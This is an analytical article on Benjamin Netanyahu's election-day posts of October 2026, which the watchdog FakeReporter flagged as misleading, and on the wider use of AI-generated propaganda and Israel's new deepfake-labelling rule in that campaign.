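# The election-day posts by Israel's prime minister that FakeReporter flagged in October 2026

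## The election, the watchdog and the television channel

On 27 October 2026, while Israelis were voting for a new parliament, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu shared on social media two reports from Channel 14, a television channel friendly to him. One described unusual crowding at polling stations in Arab towns and came with a picture of what looked like a crowd of voters in Sakhnin, an Arab town in the north. The other alleged that somebody was spoiling the paper slips of right-wing parties. The next day FakeReporter, an Israeli non-governmental group that tracks online disinformation and fake accounts, listed both posts among the misleading content of election day and said that an AI image generator had produced the Sakhnin picture. *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* (roughly, "Queues that never were, slips that nobody spoiled"; Kahan [קאהאן], 2026) reported the findings on the news site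 Ynet the same day.

The two posts had different faults. Arab turnout was up, so the first post's claim had some truth in it, but its picture was fake. In the second post, the claim itself was the problem. The Central Elections Committee, which runs Israel's national elections and had told parties that year to label propaganda made with AI, said it had looked for systematic spoiling and found no evidence of it. FakeReporter is a watchdog, and its listing has no legal force.

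### The vote, and why Arab turnout mattered

Israelis elect the 120 members of the Knesset, their parliament, from party lists in a single nationwide constituency. A list needs 3.25% of the valid votes to win seats, and 61 seats make a majority. The incumbent, Netanyahu, led Likud and a right-wing and religious coalition. His main rival was Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief of staff with a new party, Yashar. In August, the AFP report *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn* (Ifrah, 2026) described a tight race.

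Arab citizens are about a fifth of Israel's population and usually vote at lower rates than Jewish citizens. In 2026 most people who voted for an Arab party chose between the Joint List, an alliance of mainly Arab parties, and Ra'am, which Mansour Abbas leads. Since the number of seats is fixed, extra votes for these lists take seats from the others. Suppose there are 5 million valid votes, all for lists above the electoral threshold, and Arab lists have 500,000 of them. The Arab lists then hold 12 seats, and a party with 1.25 million votes holds 30. If another 200,000 Arab citizens vote for the same lists and everyone else votes as before, the Arab lists rise to about 16 seats and the big party falls to about 29. The threshold also rises, from 162,500 votes to 169,000, which could leave a small ally of the big party below it.

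Margins of that size decide Israeli elections. In 2022 Netanyahu's bloc won 64 seats with slightly under half the vote, partly because two lists opposed to it, the Arab party Balad and the left-wing Meretz, fell just short of the electoral threshold. In 2026, practically any seat won by an Arab list left his bloc further from the 61 needed for a majority.

Arab seats were a less certain gain for Eisenkot's side. They could deny Netanyahu a majority, but they could help form a different government only if the Jewish opposition parties were willing to rely on them. Ra'am had sat in a governing coalition in 2021 and 2022, and the right campaigned against a repeat. The Seventh Eye (2026), an Israeli media watchdog, quotes a Channel 14 broadcast of 1 July that attacked Eisenkot for supposedly planning to govern with Abbas and Ahmad Tibi, a Joint List lawmaker.

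On election day, Tibi worried that too few Arabs were voting. He said turnout in Arab towns was higher than in the past but still well below turnout in Jewish towns, and that the gap could hurt the result. This account comes from EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026), a short item relaying the Turkish agency Anadolu. Both camps therefore had a reason to talk about Arab turnout, Netanyahu's to frighten its supporters into voting and Tibi's to keep its supporters from becoming complacent.

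Netanyahu had used Arab turnout this way before. On election day, 17 March 2015, Likud feared losing to the centre-left Zionist Union. Netanyahu posted a short video on Facebook warning that right-wing rule was in danger, that Arab voters were going to the polls "in droves", and that left-wing organisations were bringing them in buses. Likud won 30 seats and the Zionist Union 24. The video's effect on the result is unknown, since it was one of several late appeals to right-wing voters. Arab turnout rose that year to a little over 60%, but stayed well below the national figure of about 72%.

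The video drew accusations of racism in Israel and criticism from the White House. Six days after it appeared, Netanyahu apologised to a group of Arab community figures at the prime minister's residence. He said he knew his words had hurt Arab citizens and that he had not meant them to. The Joint List, which had just become the third-largest faction in the Knesset, rejected the apology.

In April 2019 Likud sent observers with hidden cameras into polling stations in Arab towns, saying it wanted to catch fraud. The Seventh Eye considers such monitoring a way to keep Arab voters at home, and says past investigations found no special pattern of vote-rigging in Arab areas.

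Because of this history, few observers took the 2026 posts as neutral remarks about queues. Kahan's subheading for the Sakhnin picture translates as "'The Arabs are streaming' – the AI version", and "streaming" to the polls is the usual Hebrew shorthand for the 2015 video. *Israel's Netanyahu resorting to racist scare tactics in last-ditch effort* (Graham-Harrison, 2026), which the Irish Examiner ran while the polls were still open, put turnout at 44.9% by 2 p.m.

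### Slips and envelopes

Israelis vote with paper slips. At the polling station, a committee drawn from the competing parties checks the voter's identity and hands over an envelope. The voter goes behind a screen, where a tray holds a stack of slips for each list, printed with the one to four letters that identify that list. Likud's letters are read "Mahal", so its appeals tell people to "vote Mahal". The voter seals one slip in the envelope, comes out and drops it into the box.

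An empty envelope counts as an invalid vote, as does one containing slips for two different lists. Writing or marks added to a slip can also disqualify it, because someone could use them to identify the voter and check on a bought or coerced vote. The polling station committee rules on doubtful slips during the count.

Each voter is alone with the tray for a moment, and could hide a rival party's slips or scribble on the top few in the hope that the next person will not notice. Isolated tampering is plausible in any Israeli election, and complaints about it are common. But any one incident does little damage, because a voter who sees a damaged slip can take another from the stack, ask the committee for fresh ones, or write a list's letters by hand on a blank slip from the tray. To shift seats, somebody would have to tamper with slips at a great many polling stations without the committees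 noticing, and a photograph of one crumpled slip cannot show that this happened.

### FakeReporter

FakeReporter grew out of the 2020 protests against Netanyahu outside the prime minister's residence on Balfour Street in Jerusalem. Its founder, Achiya Schatz, was live-streaming one of them when a far-right mob attacked him. The police then asked for hard drives, although the footage was publicly available online, and Schatz concluded that they could not cope with digital threats. This account comes from *Learnings from our event with Fake Reporter* by the New Israel Fund, one of the group's funders. Schatz and other activists set up a website where anyone could report suspicious accounts or posts for staff and volunteers to investigate. By 2023 the group had 15 full-time staff and more than 3,000 volunteers. During the Gaza war it turned to authenticating images and videos, as Michigan Public's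 *Is it true or not?* (2023) describes. Before that, it had mainly helped people harassed online for speaking out against corruption.

Much of FakeReporter's election work concerns fake accounts. A few days before the 2022 election, Twitter removed 40 that FakeReporter had exposed, according to New Israel Fund's *Deplatforming Disinformation Accounts on Twitter* (2022). The accounts had urged two far-right leaders, Itamar Ben-Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich, to run separately. In 2025 FakeReporter wrote to every member of the Knesset about "sleeper cells", pages that pose as ordinary fan groups for a politician, gather followers and wait. Its example was a Facebook group for Naama Lazimi, a lawmaker of the left-wing Democrats, which had thousands of Israeli members and an Iranian operator. Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns* reports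 the warning and names Nir Rozin as FakeReporter's chief executive.

The warnings continued through the summer of 2026. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) describes a report by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute on networks from Iran, Russia and Qatar. FakeReporter told AFP that Iranian networks ran most of the campaigns it had found, and that Israeli media had reported material from nearly a fifth of them as genuine. In one case that Ifrah recounts, an account called "Daniel Omer" posted a picture of Netanyahu and his wife surrounded by soldiers, with a caption wishing them the same end as the Ceaușescus, the Romanian ruling couple shot in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters spread it as proof of incitement against him. FakeReporter said the account appeared to belong to an Iranian operation.

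In a domestic case a month before the vote, FakeReporter reported more than 100 profiles with AI-generated pictures that posed as Israelis, promoted Ben-Gvir's party Otzma Yehudit and attacked its competitors in near-identical language. FakeReporter linked them to the office of the party's campaign manager, Ofer Rosenbaum, according to *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026). Ben-Gvir denied it, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *Itamar Ben-Gvir allegedly linked to bot army attacking his political rivals*, nobody has publicly confirmed that Rosenbaum's firm ran the accounts.

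Ben-Gvir's office also attacked FakeReporter itself. It called the group "FakeReporter of the radical left" and said, without offering evidence, that "an army of foreign money interfering in Israeli elections" stood behind its backers.

Some of the charge is fair as a description of the group's origins, though whether the group is "interfering in Israeli elections" is a separate question. Schatz used to be the communications director of Breaking the Silence, which publishes soldiers' testimony about Israel's conduct in the occupied territories and which Netanyahu has long attacked. Another co-founder, Ori Kol, also founded Mehazkim, which the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The basis for democratic discourse in the age of social media* describes as the country's largest "liberal-leaning" media project. The seed money came from the New Israel Fund, a US-based charity that supports liberal and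 civil-rights groups in Israel and is a regular target of the Israeli right. According to the Sigrid Rausing Trust's *FakeReporter*, the British-based trust also gives a grant, which the New Israel Fund distributes. The group does therefore receive foreign money, and its funders disclose this publicly.

The group's record is also evidence against the idea that it works only for one camp. Most of the September network's victims were on the right: Smotrich, the new right-wing candidate Ofer Winter, and Channel 14 itself, whose staff the fake profiles mocked as Netanyahu's mercenaries. Winter had already benefited earlier that month, when X removed about 100 fake accounts that had been attacking him, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Fake X accounts targeting People of Israel leader Ofer Winter removed*. A sceptic can reply that exposing Ben-Gvir is still exposing the right. Political leanings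 probably affect what a watchdog chooses to investigate more than its findings on whether a particular picture came out of an image generator, which people with other politics can check for themselves.

### Channel 14

Both reports that Netanyahu shared came from Channel 14, a commercial channel owned by the Mirilashvili family. It began as a small broadcaster of Jewish heritage programmes and later became a right-wing news and talk channel. In 2023 and 2024 its evening shows often drew the country's second-largest news audience, after Channel 12. Its viewers lean heavily to the right. The channel's ties to the prime minister's camp are partly personal. Yaakov Bardugo, whom The Seventh Eye identifies as Netanyahu's political adviser, usually co-hosts one of its main programmes.

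In May 2026 The Seventh Eye published a list of 11 narratives that it considered false or illegitimate and expected to hear in the campaign, including claims that a "deep state" was plotting against Netanyahu and that the election would be stolen. It then used AI and human analysis to count them in the evening broadcasts of the five main channels during June and July. Channel 14 accounted for more than half of the instances, and for the most severe ones.

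That count needs to be read with care, because The Seventh Eye wrote the list and considers Channel 14 a propaganda outlet, not journalism. Most of the items are arguments that the right makes, so a channel that gives the right most of its airtime was bound to score high. The size of the gap is still striking, and the other channels aired some of the items too. However, the claim that Arab polling stations are especially prone to fraud appeared only on i24, a rival channel.

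FakeReporter had also disputed Channel 14's footage before election day. During the war with Iran in early 2026, the channel aired a video that it said showed crowds in Tehran chanting "Bibi joon", Persian for "dear Bibi", in support of Netanyahu. FakeReporter later said the chant was AI-generated, according to The Forward's March 2026 article *Is Netanyahu dead?* In those weeks Channel 12 and i24, as well as Channel 14, showed clips from a combat flight simulator as if they were real American operations over Iran, and Channel 12's military correspondent apologised on air.

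## AI images in the campaign and the rule on marking them

The parties also made their own AI images. From January, most of the ones that caused disputes carried the same message, that a rival would govern with Arab politicians. Likud used this message most, but a right-wing competitor also used it against Netanyahu. For the first half of the year, no Israeli rule specifically required anyone to label such images.

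### From the Bennett picture to the masks video

In January, Likud's official accounts posted a picture of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, two former prime ministers in the opposition, celebrating with the leaders of the Arab parties, their hands clasped and raised. The event never took place. Bennett called the picture a "malicious forgery" and complained to the police, according to The Forward's *Netanyahu deploys AI videos as political weapon*. Lapid's campaign wrote to Noam Sohlberg, the Supreme Court justice who chaired the Central Elections Committee. *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda*, a commentary from the Israel Democracy Institute, a Jerusalem think tank, described both steps as largely symbolic. The picture had reached WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes.

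Petitioning Sohlberg worked better. *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, a summary by the law firm S. Horowitz, explains that he dismissed a first petition because Bennett's side had not warned Likud beforehand, then granted a second. Sohlberg ordered Likud to take the picture down from every platform under Section 13 of the Elections (Propaganda Methods) Law of 1959, which forbids propaganda that unfairly interferes with another list's propaganda. He would not make Likud publish a correction, because the petition had come a week late and a correction might only revive the story and serve the propaganda again.

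The Israel Democracy Institute's commentary calls the picture AI-generated. Sohlberg was more cautious, because nobody had given him an expert opinion or pointed to features peculiar to AI, and he noted that ordinary editing software might have produced it. "Doctored" is therefore the safer word. The distinction did not affect the result, since section 13 applies whatever tool is used. Sohlberg thought a clear, visible notice on the picture might well have removed the near-certainty that it would deceive voters, but he declined to create a general labelling duty and left that to the Knesset.

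Netanyahu was also a target of AI images. In February Avigdor Liberman, a right-wing critic of his, posted one of the prime minister holding hands with Mansour Abbas in front of heart-shaped flowers, with the caption "Happy Valentine's Day." It was an obvious joke, but Netanyahu responded by calling it a doctored AI photo and posting a real one of Liberman meeting Abbas. Liberman replied with ten posts of Netanyahu meeting Arab leaders since the 1990s, including Yasser Arafat. Nobody seems to have taken this exchange to the elections committee.

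On 29 April, shortly after Bennett and Lapid announced that they would run together, Netanyahu posted an AI-generated video in which the two embrace and then peel off their faces to reveal Ahmad Tibi and Mansour Abbas. The post was captioned "Taking off the masks" and had more than a million views within about a week. Likud also posted an image of Bennett and Lapid as children in the back seat of a car that Abbas was driving.

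The New Arab's *Israel PM Netanyahu posts AI video of political rivals transforming into Palestinians* (2026) reports that users of X called the video racist and that some recalled Netanyahu's earlier scares about Arab voters. The main Hebrew Community Note, a correction that users write and rate, accused Netanyahu of having been the first to invite Abbas into a government, but did not mention that the video was synthetic. Some critics found the note racist as well, because it treated contact with an Arab party as the offence. Neither The New Arab nor The Forward mentions a label on the video. A label would have changed little, since critics objected to the video's message and no viewer could have thought that Bennett was wearing a rubber face.

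Arik Rudnitzky, who studies Arab society at the Israel Democracy Institute, told The Forward that these attacks targeted Jewish politicians and their voters and were not meant to delegitimise Arab voters. His description fits the spring material quite well, but it is a weaker fit for the election-day post about crowded Arab polling stations, which was about Arab voters.

### The July videos

By July Eisenkot had become Netanyahu's main opponent, and on the night of 20 July Netanyahu and Likud published an AI-generated video about him. In it, Eisenkot runs with open arms towards a young man whose shirt reads "Israeli unity", but swerves at the last moment and hugs Mansour Abbas instead. Many viewers thought the young man looked like Eisenkot's son Gal, a reservist killed in December 2023 when a tunnel in Gaza blew up.

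The criticism came from Netanyahu's own side as well as from opponents. Limor Livnat, a former Likud minister, asked how low he could go. Einav Zangauker, whose son was held hostage by Hamas for 738 days, wrote that when she first saw Eisenkot run, she imagined his son Gal running towards him. Ynet's *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot's fallen son* reports these reactions. Netanyahu's team denied any connection with Gal, and the video never names the young man in it. Likud then republished the video with a woman in his place. Alongside the new version, Netanyahu complained about "false conspiracy theories" and repeated that Eisenkot could not form a government without the Arab parties and Yair Golan, who leads the left-wing Democrats.

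The published evidence does not show whether the resemblance was deliberate or an accident of the image generator. Neither Ynet nor i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad* (2026) mentions a label. Eisenkot's party, Yashar, responded with a series of real clips of Likud politicians praising Abbas.

Yashar also used AI, and lost a case over it. On 10 July Eisenkot posted a video, two and a quarter minutes long, in which he walks through changing scenes and talks about his 41 years in the army. Most of the people and landscapes around him were AI-generated, including soldiers on patrol in Lebanon, soldiers saluting at a ceremony and two soldiers bringing bad news to a family's door. Likud petitioned on 21 July. It relied on section 2A of the 1959 law, which forbids using public assets, including intangible ones, in propaganda, and the dispute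 did not involve labelling.

Eisenkot argued that anyone can use an image generator, so he had no unfair access to the army. Sohlberg (2026) rejected this on 6 August in *תב"כ 87/26* (election case 87/26). He reasoned that everyone would agree that dressing hired actors in army uniforms would be using the army's uniform for the campaign, and that generating the soldiers digitally is no different. The argument about equal access addressed only one of the section's purposes. The others were to keep public assets for the public and to keep the army out of party politics, and Sohlberg found that the video harmed both. He ordered Eisenkot and his party to remove it from all their accounts and to pay Likud 5,000 shekels in costs. Eisenkot had also pointed to a picture of Netanyahu with soldiers on Likud's Facebook page. Sohlberg replied that one side's breach does not excuse the other's, and noted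 that a separate petition about that picture was pending.

### What the marking rule requires

At the start of the year, Eitan Ginzburg, a lawmaker on the elections committee, asked Sohlberg to act on AI and foreign interference, according to Ynet's *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*. After the Bennett picture, the Israel Democracy Institute doubted that the Knesset could still pass a labelling law and wanted Sohlberg to treat any AI portrayal of a rival as unfair interference under section 13, which would have amounted to a ban. The Knesset eventually passed a law requiring disclosure instead.

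The new provision, section 2A2 of the 1959 law, appeared in the official gazette on 16 July as part of a package for the coming election. It lapses a year after election day. Sohlberg signed the detailed rules under it on 24 July, and they took effect on 26 July for anything first published from that day. The lawyer Yaron Meiri (2026) sets out these dates and quotes the section in a warning letter to Netanyahu's adviser Yonatan Urich.

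Under the rule, "a person who publishes election propaganda that is a deepfake" must attach a clear and prominent notice that the content was not originally recorded. The rule defines a deepfake as visual or audio content with a figure, place, event, document or other object that "may appear" to have been originally recorded but that somebody created or materially altered by digital means. The definition refers to digital means and does not mention AI, so a petitioner no longer has to show whether a picture came from an image generator or from ordinary editing software. Bennett's side lacked that evidence in the winter.

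*Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes the rules' two standard symbols for the notice, one for wholly or mostly synthetic content and one for materially altered content. A publisher can use a written statement instead, and can limit it to an identified part of the content. On an image, the lettering must be at least 5% of the image's height or 10 points, whichever is greater, in a contrasting colour on a plain background. A video must show the notice throughout, and a sound recording must have it read out at the start and end. Someone who follows the rules is presumed to have met the disclosure duty, but other legal requirements still apply, so a correctly labelled video can still break section 13.

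News reports described the rule more narrowly than its wording. MigNews (2026), a Russian-language site, reported that the rule applied to participants in election campaigns, and the Israeli press tended to describe it as an instruction to the parties. The section refers to "a person", which Meiri reads as including an individual who posts on a personal account.

Enforcement runs mainly through petitions to the committee's chair under section 17B of the 1959 law. The chair can order removal, issue an injunction and award costs. In the summer's cases, the costs awarded were trivial for a national campaign, and the orders were slow. Eisenkot's video had been online for 27 days when Sohlberg ruled. He had declined to issue an interim order, partly because Likud had waited 11 days to petition. This procedure can get posts removed in July, but it is too slow to do much about what a party posts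 while people are voting.

In a June 2026 opinion for the Knesset committee considering the bill, the Israel Democracy Institute cites a study in which people recognised synthetic images only 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The institute also concedes that labelling does not necessarily make a message less persuasive. It argues for labels because voters are entitled to know what they are looking at, and because journalists and rivals can then hold a party to a norm. That seems the right way to defend the rule, which looks weak as a way to stop propaganda from working, even if everyone complied.

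TikTok's own rules for the election banned paid political advertising and required users to label realistic AI content, The Jerusalem Post reported. The company also promised to remove fabrications that could mislead voters.

### The first cases

On the day the marking rule took effect, Sohlberg decided a case that had begun in June. Smotrich, the finance minister and leader of the Religious Zionism party, had posted a video in which a figure resembling Eisenkot shakes hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, before Mansour Abbas joins them. The video also shows a Palestinian flag replacing an Israeli one. Eisenkot's party and a civic association both petitioned. The party called the video a "manipulative attempt" to deceive the electorate, according to The Jerusalem Post.

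This video did have a caption saying it had been edited with AI. Sohlberg held that this was not enough, because the way Facebook displays posts meant users would not consistently notice the caption. Israel National News reports that the ground for the decision was unfair interference, so the case rested on section 13 rather than the new rule. The decision still showed parties what Sohlberg expected of a label. He ordered Smotrich and the party to delete the video from every platform they controlled, and Meiri puts the costs at 10,000 shekels.

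Urich, who advised both Netanyahu and Likud on communications and strategy, began testing the new rule that evening. Baz (2026) writes in *יונתן אוריך מפרסם תעמולת AI למען נתניהו* (roughly, "Yonatan Urich publishes AI propaganda for Netanyahu") that Urich heard about the rules and hurried to post a series of AI images without disclosure. Meiri's letter lists four from that night. All four look like photographs of a giant Likud poster, set on the seafront at Paphos in Cyprus, in a square in Tehran, in the bombed Dahiyeh district of Beirut and in the ruins of Khan Younis in Gaza. A 14-second video followed two days later, showing figures resembling dead enemies of Israel, among them Yahya Sinwar and Hassan Nasrallah, playing backgammon in hell.

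The sixth post, on 29 July, was Urich's 15-second video captioned "It was good". It showed Netanyahu and President Trump in the Oval Office, where they had met the day before. In it, Trump remarks that Eisenkot has no government without Yair Golan and the Arabs, Netanyahu agrees, and Trump asks who Eisenkot is, to the sound of an audience laughing. According to Meiri, the meeting had been closed to the press and the Israeli side had released only still photographs.

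Meiri demanded that Urich remove or label all six by ten o'clock that night. They then had about 152,000 views combined. Yashar's lawyers wrote separately about the Trump video in *מכתב התראה בעניין הפרת חוק הבחירות (דרכי תעמולה), התשי"ט–1959* (2026), a warning letter about a breach of the 1959 law, and gave Likud and Urich 24 hours. They also objected that Likud had mocked a friendly president. Both letters threatened further legal steps. They state one side's case and are not findings that Urich broke the law.

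Meiri expected the posts to be defended as jokes. His main answer was that a label is simple and cheap to add and does not weaken a legitimate message. He also argued that the section has no exception for satire. He is right, but the section still covers only content that "may appear" to have been originally recorded. The backgammon game in hell, which Meiri himself describes as an animated scene, is unlikely to meet that test. The billboards arguably do, because they looked like street photographs and people share pictures without the captions that make the joke plain, though few Israelis can have believed that Likud was advertising in Khan Younis. The case against the Trump video is much stronger, because it showed two real people saying invented words at a meeting that had actually taken place a day earlier.

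The poster in the first five posts shows Netanyahu in front of a dense crowd of smiling young people with Israeli flags. In the letter, Meiri also asserts that none of these people exists, but he offers no technical analysis to support this. If he is right, the party's own advertising contained a synthetic crowd three months before the disputed picture from Sakhnin.

### From August to the eve of the vote

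By the time CTech published *1,097 AI posts and counting*, "This is AI", a monitoring project at the Open University of Israel, had found 1,097 items made at least partly with AI among politicians' and parties' posts since 28 July, or 12.7% of everything they had published. Likud's politicians posted 70% of these items. Everyone else posted roughly 330, including a clip by Debbie Bitton, who is on Bennett and Lapid's joint list. The 70% does not show how heavily Likud relied on AI, because a party that posts more overall can have more AI items without using AI more often. Not every item needed a notice, since using AI for part of a post does not by itself make the post a deepfake under the law.

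Globes (2026) found that in September Likud was still using AI the most, Yashar was using it less than before, and smaller parties had started using it, with Shas and Ben-Gvir campaigning against the attorney general. It also reported a ruling by Sohlberg that set a limit for Benny Gantz, the former defence minister, in a dispute over whether propaganda may show children who do not exist.

Late that month Likud published an AI-generated video attacking two journalists, Ronen Bergman and Guy Peleg, after new revelations about Netanyahu's conduct before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Seventh Eye judged that the video broke the committee's rules, though its opinion carries less weight than a ruling. Section 13 protects rival lists, not journalists, so the disclosure duty was the more natural basis for a complaint. The Jerusalem Post editorial *Israel must enforce its new election rules*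 had already argued that the rules needed enforcing.

Two days before the vote, an image of a nuclear explosion in Tel Aviv became part of the campaign. Israelis knew that no bomb had gone off, but the definition covers content that may look recorded, even if nobody believes it. On that reading, a piece of propaganda needs a notice if it shows a photorealistic explosion but not if it shows a cartoon of one.

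### Sharing a broadcaster's report

In the main summer cases, a politician, a party or an adviser posted AI-generated material directly. On election day, Netanyahu shared a Channel 14 report containing a picture that FakeReporter said was made with an image generator. Whether the marking rule covers such a post depends on how the phrase "a person who publishes election propaganda" is interpreted.

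The law does not define who counts as publishing content. The Israel Democracy Institute warned in June, when the bill had the same wording, that it could cover established news organisations and ordinary users who shared a picture without knowing it was synthetic. The institute also worried that a narrow reading might cover only whoever uploaded the content and not the candidate who had ordered it. It proposed guidelines under which parties and candidates would label anything they shared for the campaign, even if someone else had made it. The Knesset kept the broad wording, and Ravia and Hammer mention no provision about sharing in their summary of the rules.

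The 1959 law doesn't define "election propaganda" either, so the chair has to decide case by case. A television item about queues at polling stations might be news when the channel runs it and propaganda when a party leader sends it to followers while the polls are open. If so, the duty to mark it could fall on the politician rather than the broadcaster.

The remaining part of the test is easier. A crowd at a polling station is an event in a place, and a realistic synthetic picture of one may appear to have been recorded. A true statement beside the picture that turnout in Arab towns had risen would not remove the need for a notice, because the duty applies to the picture. The notice could be limited to the picture.

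As Meiri quotes it, the duty does not depend on whether the publisher knows the content is synthetic. Read literally, it would bind a prime minister whom a television channel had fooled, and also a pensioner who forwarded the same report to a family group. A judge might well interpret "publishes" narrowly enough to exempt the pensioner. But if no share counted as publishing, a party could have a friendly channel publish the picture first and then share it without a label. The wording therefore supports applying the duty to a party leader who shares such a report during a campaign, but it does not settle whether sharing counts as publishing.

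## The posts about crowds at Arab polling stations

The Channel 14 report with the Sakhnin picture was one of a series of posts on X in which Netanyahu told Likud voters to hurry to vote and said that Arabs were turning out in large numbers. It included the phrase "unusual crowding at polling stations in the Arab sector". "Sector" is common Hebrew shorthand for Israel's Arab citizens.

### From the afternoon to the close of voting

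Polling stations in most towns were open from seven in the morning until ten at night. Kahan does not give the time of the Channel 14 post, but press reports show the latest time the series could have begun. Graham-Harrison's article on Netanyahu's "scare tactics" is timestamped 4:35 p.m. Israel time, and Middle East Monitor's *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026) followed at 4:47 p.m. At least one crowd picture must have been online before then, probably for some time, since the Joint List had to notice it and respond. By 5:09 p.m. the accusation was specifically that the image was AI-generated, as Haberler's *Ortak Liste, Netanyahu'yu yapay zekayla üretilmiş sahte görsel paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026) shows.

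The wording of two of the written posts is known. One opened with "This is an emergency call!" and said the future of the Jewish state was at stake. It contrasted higher-than-usual turnout in the Arab sector with low turnout among right-wing voters, and told readers to vote Mahal now and bring as many people as they could. The other warned Israelis that unless they woke up they would get "a government of Mansour Abbas and Ahmed Tibi", according to the Reuters report by Cornwell (2026), *Netanyahu warns of Arab voter surge in Israel's election*. Neither source gives a time for these posts.

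Netanyahu also reused a photograph of Tibi standing beside a bus, which Tibi himself had posted several days earlier. According to EconoTimes, Netanyahu's version linked the bus to the transport of voters and cited reports of long queues in Arab towns. Anyone who remembered the 2015 video, with its buses full of Arab voters, would easily have recognized the allusion. Nobody seems to have called the photograph synthetic, but it was taken before election day and so could not show anyone travelling to vote that day.

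Two later posts can be timed to the minute because X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number. Removing the last 22 binary digits leaves the number of milliseconds since a fixed point in November 2010. *Bibi’s last card was fear* (Mendel, 2026), a British blogger's hostile account of the campaign, links directly to several of Netanyahu's posts, and the links contain these numbers. By this calculation, a post showing women in face coverings at a polling station went up at 6:07 p.m. An AI clip warning Israelis not to hand Mansour Abbas the keys to the country went up at 8:07 p.m., a little under two hours before voting ended.

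By the same calculation, another AI clip, in which Arab politicians lull Likud voters to sleep, was posted at 5:34 p.m. the day before the election, so the theme appeared before there was any turnout to report. It also appeared offline on election day. Witnesses told Reuters that people drove cars with Likud flags through Jerusalem, playing the Muslim call to prayer and urging others to vote because "Arabs are voting".

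Israelis call this kind of last-minute alarm a "gevalt" campaign, from the Yiddish cry of distress, and parties from every camp run them. Most of Netanyahu's election-day posts fit this pattern, but the disputed picture went further because it was presented as evidence.

### How far the picture travelled

The Channel 14 post had more than 2 million views, not counting those of its imitators, by the evening of 28 October, when Kahan's article appeared. For comparison, the April video in which Bennett and Lapid pull off their faces took about a week to pass 1 million.

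Kahan names two of the people who amplified it, the coalition lawmaker Almog Cohen and the broadcaster Yinon Magal, who is best known as a host on Channel 14. The report went from Channel 14 to the prime minister and then to the followers of one of the channel's own hosts, who could easily mistake a single source for three that agreed.

The post's two million views don't show how many of Israel's roughly 7 million eligible voters saw it. One person scrolling past twice can add two views, and foreign readers are counted too. The figure also dates from almost a day after the polls closed. By then the picture had become news, and some of the views must have come from people who went to look at it because they had heard it was fake. It is not known how many Israelis saw the post while they could still vote, or whether any of them went to a polling station because of it.

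### One picture or several

The accounts disagree about what the picture showed. Kahan, citing FakeReporter, says it showed masses of voters in Sakhnin. EconoTimes, citing Anadolu, says Netanyahu described a crowd outside a polling station in Rahat. Cornwell doesn't name a town, but says the image showed Arabs waiting to vote, including women in niqabs, veils that leave only the eyes uncovered. Mendel also describes women in face coverings, and says Netanyahu shared "the same image" repeatedly.

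Sakhnin and Rahat are hard to confuse. Sakhnin is a Galilee town with a Muslim majority and a Christian minority. Rahat is a Bedouin city in the Negev desert, about 170 kilometres to the south.

The accounts may describe a single picture with two captions. Channel 14 may have said it showed Sakhnin, and Netanyahu may have said in a separate post that it showed Rahat. Or the location may have been changed by mistake between his Hebrew post and an English summary of a Turkish agency's report. EconoTimes is a weak source for such a detail. A single picture would also explain why the accounts are so similar, and it fits Mendel's remark about repetition.

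The case for at least two pictures is somewhat better. Reuters described a series of posts. The veils also suit Rahat more than Sakhnin, since niqabs are much more common among Bedouin women in the Negev than in Galilee. In a Community Note on the 6:07 p.m. post, X users objected, according to Mendel, that the image was not from this election. That objection fits an old photograph much better than a picture that an image generator had just produced.

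The descriptions alone cannot establish how many pictures there were, although two looks a little more likely than one. The note may have been wrong, or may have meant only that no such scene took place that day. An image generator prompted for Arab voters might well put veils on women in Sakhnin, too.

Whether there was one picture or two affects the verdict. FakeReporter's finding is about the picture in the Channel 14 report, which was said to show Sakhnin. If the Rahat picture was a different one, the only support for calling it AI-generated is an accusation by the Joint List, which was competing for votes that afternoon. The Community Note would even be evidence against that accusation, since an old photograph with a new caption is misleading but not AI-generated. Coverage that refers to "the fake image" does not distinguish between these possibilities.

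### The evidence that an image generator made it

FakeReporter called the Sakhnin picture entirely fake, but Kahan doesn't say how FakeReporter reached that conclusion. He mentions no visual error, watermark or detector score, and no comparison with a real polling station in Sakhnin.

Two days after the vote, Sky News Arabia (2026) reported in *نتنياهو يستخدم "صورا مزيفة" للتحذير من إقبال الناخبين العرب* (roughly, "Netanyahu uses 'fake images' to warn of Arab voter turnout") that the BBC had also investigated and found Netanyahu using "fake" pictures to warn of heavy voting for Arab parties. The summary does not describe the BBC's method. Its wording is also looser than FakeReporter's, because "fake" could cover an edited or old photograph as well as a synthetic image. The headline's plural, "images", is slight evidence that there were several, although the article's web address uses the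 singular. The page's keywords include Sakhnin, which suggests that the BBC looked at the same picture as FakeReporter, or at least one with the same supposed location.

Two organisations reached compatible conclusions, but the sources that report them do not show how they did so. Some of the usual checks could prove much more than others here.

Visual inspection is the quickest method. In a crowd scene, an examiner would check any writing and the background, where image generators have tended to merge bodies or repeat faces. A polling station in Sakhnin would have notices in Hebrew and Arabic, and garbled letters on an official sign would be close to conclusive evidence that the image was generated. A general impression that the picture looks artificial would be much weaker evidence, because people guessing by eye did barely better than chance in the study that the Israel Democracy Institute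 cited to the Knesset in June.

A watermark would be stronger evidence. Google, for example, puts an invisible pattern called SynthID into the pixels of images from its generators, and a matching tool can find it even after some cropping or compression. Some other companies attach signed information about the image's origin to the file, but this often disappears when somebody takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a social network. Finding either would nearly settle the question, but their absence would show very little because many generators add neither.

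Detection software gives a probability, and it sometimes labels real material as fake or fake material as real, particularly with small, heavily compressed copies like those that circulate on X. A score from one such program alone would be weak evidence for a statement as firm as FakeReporter's.

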